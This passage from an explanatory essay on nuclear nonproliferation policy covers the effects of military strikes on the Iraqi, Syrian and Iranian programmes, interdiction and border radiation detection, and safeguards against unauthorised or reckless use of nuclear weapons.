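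This may overstate how much choice China had. Cutting off supplies might have brought down the North Korean government, leaving loose nuclear material and a wave of refugees on China's border. North Korea's artillery was probably just as important as its patron. It deterred an American attack in 1994, when North Korea was at its weakest after losing Soviet support. Syria had no comparable threat against Israel, which bombed Syria's reactor.

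The Agreed Framework delayed North Korea's production of plutonium, although critics see it as payment for promises that the country broke. The known reactor made no plutonium for eight years, and the government resumed production within months of the agreement's collapse. But there was no political change in North Korea that would have made the delay useful. Now that the country has weapons, there are even fewer options, since no government has ever tried to disarm a nuclear-armed state by force.

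### Attacks on nuclear sites

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known attack on a nuclear programme since 1941, along with cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but held back. They found 16 attacks up to 2007. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), a blog post about the results, reports that only two came in peacetime: Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and of the Syrian reactor in 2007.

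Both peacetime raids caused fairly modest delays to the target's programme. Wartime raids were less effective, often because the attackers missed the important sites or did not know where they were. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify legally. With only two peacetime cases, these findings do not establish a statistical pattern.

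A companion study, Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found little sign that the prospect of retaliation deters governments from attacking nuclear programs. Governments are more likely to attack when they think the other side might use nuclear weapons. North Korea in 1994 looks like an exception, and a pattern across many cases may be a poor guide to a country that can devastate its neighbour's capital within hours.

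Both sides of the debate usually cite Osirak. Defenders of the raid argue that it kept Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer tested this claim with new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. Ten years later, despite a great deal of waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

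She adds in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq had intended the reactor to build expertise rather than to produce plutonium for bombs. If so, Israel destroyed something less dangerous than it thought and made its opponent more determined. But nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor and ten undisturbed years, so the raid may still have left it further from a bomb than it would otherwise have been.

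The outside world also became less vigilant after 1981, while the new programme grew in secret. In the Gulf War of 1991, American bombers missed much of it because their planners did not know it was there. Force made it possible to end the programme, but inspectors did most of the work of finding and dismantling it after the war.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country with little nuclear industry may decide that starting again is too expensive. One that can already make its own nuclear material can rebuild more quickly, and has more officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. In 2011 she named Iran as a country where an attack could hasten a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps were also sceptical about attacking Iran, because its facilities were spread over many places, it might have others nobody knew of, and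 it depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq or Syria had.

### Iran after two rounds of attack

According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not ordered one. But Iran had been close to the nuclear weapons threshold for more than a year. That June, Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

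President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. People disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the time Iran would need to rebuild its programme from the time it would need to make one weapon. A country that has kept its enriched uranium could lose most of its nuclear industry and still be fairly close to a bomb.

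Before June 2025, American agencies thought Iran could make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in three to six months. After that month's strikes, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald. By these estimates, the strikes added three to nine months.

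The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 did not add to that estimate in its first two months. American forces mostly attacked conventional military targets and Iran's leadership, although Israel hit several nuclear sites. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. The United States considered sending troops to seize the uranium.

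The real setback may be larger. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, the physicist who studied al-Qaeda's papers, thinks that losing their know-how makes an Iranian bomb much less certain to work. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others argue that Iran can no longer defend its sites if it tries to build one. Both points are reasonable, but they concern what could happen after somebody notices the attempt.

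That matters because the estimates count from the day Iran decides to build a weapon, but other governments can respond only once they find out. Suppose that before the strikes Iran needed five months, and inspectors would have raised the alarm after one. Other governments would have had four months to act. If Iran now needs eleven months but nobody notices for eight, they have three. In this example, the strikes give other governments more time to act only if somebody would notice in less than seven months.

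Israeli and American spies seem to know a lot about Iran, so they might well notice sooner. But the IAEA can no longer help much. In its November 2026 report, the agency admitted that it could not rule out that someone had diverted the declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. The referral is unlikely to achieve much by itself, because Russia and China can veto any new penalty.

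The attacks may also have given Iran a better reason to want a bomb. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested in the war's seventh month that Iran's case for building one might be growing. Iran has suffered two rounds of attack while nuclear-armed North Korea has suffered none, and Iranian officials have almost certainly noticed the difference. But a decision to build a bomb would risk a third round, and no public evidence shows that they have made that decision.

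So far, force has not produced a settlement either. In June 2026, American officials described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting then resumed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that by July American intelligence analysts expected further strikes to leave Iran's negotiating position unchanged. In November the two governments were talking quietly, but Newsroom America's *FDD Brief* (2026) reported that Western officials thought another round of mass strikes had become more likely.

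What happens to Iran's enriched uranium is probably the best test of any outcome. Iran's security chief insists that it will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. His position does not rule out diluting the uranium inside Iran, but inspectors would have to be there to confirm the dilution.

The 2015 nuclear agreement was designed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, with inspectors watching. The strikes achieved a similar delay, but without inspectors. However, some of the agreement's main limits were temporary, and it depended on American politics. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran then built up the uranium stock that the bombers could not destroy.

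### Arresting a small group

A small group that has been detected is usually much easier to stop than a government. Police can arrest people in their own country without risking a war or asking a patron's permission. In 2006 and 2010, for instance, Georgian police caught smugglers with small amounts of highly enriched uranium by having undercover officers pose as buyers, which let them detect the crime and stop it at almost the same time.

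Officers who detect a nuclear plot can find it hard to decide when to make arrests. If they act at once, they may lack the evidence for a conviction or fail to find the rest of the material, but they may lose track of the material if they wait. Early arrest will usually be the better choice, even if some suspects later go free, because the possible harm is so great.

Delay in stopping a group after detecting it can give the group time to attack. If it already has a weapon, it may use it because the police are close. Japanese police found chemical traces of sarin production near one of Aum Shinrikyo's sites in late 1994 and planned a large raid for 22 March 1995. The cult learned that a raid was coming and released sarin in Tokyo on 20 March, apparently to disrupt the raid.

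Arrest also depends on a government willing and able to carry it out. Without one, a small group is almost as hard to stop as a state. Nobody could simply arrest al-Qaeda's leaders in Afghanistan while the Taliban protected them, and removing the Islamic State from Mosul took a nine-month battle.

### Interdiction and border detection

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because nobody had a legal right to keep the cargo. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative the following year to improve such operations. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, promising to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods where the law allows, share information, and hold joint exercises.

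The Proliferation Security Initiative has no treaty, headquarters or inspectors, and it created no new right to stop ships. A navy normally still needs the consent of the country where a ship is registered to stop it at sea. The United States has signed agreements with several large shipping registries to get that consent quickly. China has never joined the initiative.

Officials often credit the Proliferation Security Initiative with the interception in October 2003 of a ship carrying enrichment equipment to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. The initiative may deserve little of that credit, because intelligence officers had penetrated A.Q. Khan's network, which supplied the equipment, well before the initiative existed, and the governments involved could probably have cooperated without it. Most later operations are secret, so outsiders cannot calculate a success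 rate. The public record suggests that interception depends on knowing which ship to stop.

Radiation detectors at borders are meant to help when there is no such tip. The United States screens nearly all the cargo containers arriving at its seaports. But many harmless goods are slightly radioactive, and officials have to find the cause of each alarm. If one container in a hundred set off an alarm, a port handling a million containers a year would have to resolve 10,000 alarms, very probably without finding a weapon.

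The Department of Homeland Security tried to improve the detectors with new machines that would identify the source of an alarm, but it cancelled the programme in 2011. The Government Accountability Office had put the lifetime cost of each machine at about $822,000, against $308,000 for the existing type. The Office and a National Academies committee had both criticised the department's testing and doubted that it had shown the benefits to be worth the money.

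These reviews give reasons not to rely on detectors, but detectors are still worth having because they can force a group to take precautions, which is the benefit Levi expects from imperfect defences. No country has ever caught a terrorist nuclear weapon at its border, presumably because there has been none to catch, so nobody knows how well detectors would work in a real case. The same is true of the American emergency teams that have searched for threatened devices since the 1970s, because every threat so far has been a hoax or a mistake.

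### Weapons that already exist

Nuclear-armed states have to stop their own people from using a weapon without permission. *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (Ackerman 2019) explains that a government wants its weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to go off otherwise. Measures that help with one aim often harm the other, a difficulty strategists call the "always/never dilemma".

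A government can keep tight control at the top or let commanders decide in some circumstances. Tight control makes a rogue launch less likely, but an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. Ackerman cites the political scientist Peter Feaver, who argues that governments delegate more when they expect to have little time, and less when they distrust their own officers. Most governments mix the two approaches. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

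The usual protections against unauthorised use include vetting staff, requiring at least two people for any critical task, and fitting weapons with locks that need a code from higher authority. Some countries have also stored warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. A lone officer would therefore need accomplices and codes, and colleagues would have a chance to intervene. No unauthorised nuclear launch is known in more than 80 years, although governments have good reason not to disclose near misses.

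These protections constrain the leader's subordinates. They check that an order really comes from the leader, but not whether the leader is right to give it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force discharged him. The arsenal would be less dependable if officers stopped to judge every order, but if they never do, nobody is left to stop a bad order from being carried out.

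American officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, confirmed this to a Senate committee in 2017, but he could not say exactly what would happen after an officer refused. A disastrous order may also be lawful, in which case the duty would not apply. In 1974, as President Nixon's position collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House, although he had no legal authority to require this.

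A leader with sole launch authority is probably the hardest actor to stop. Such a leader doesn't need to steal, smuggle or build a weapon, and no police force would arrest them. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and nobody can call it back. The American Constitution lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet remove a president's powers, but they would have to act before the president gave the order. In practice, the main safeguards are who holds the office and what the people around them are willing to do.

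India and Pakistan formally give the decision to use nuclear weapons to councils of senior figures, though outsiders cannot tell how these councils would behave in a crisis. In North Korea, a 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command. The law also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system, so an attempt to kill him to prevent a launch could cause one.

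Requiring a second person's consent would help most if that person judged independently. If a leader had a one in 1,000 chance each year of giving a disastrous order, and the second person would refuse such an order nine times out of ten, the risk would fall to one in 10,000. The reduction would be smaller if the leader had chosen the second person for loyalty, or if both saw the same false warning.

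Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike argue that requiring a second person's approval could delay retaliation and tempt an enemy to strike first. This argument is much weaker when the president is considering using nuclear weapons first, because there is usually no incoming missile to force a quick decision. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president can use nuclear weapons first, but Congress has never passed such a law.
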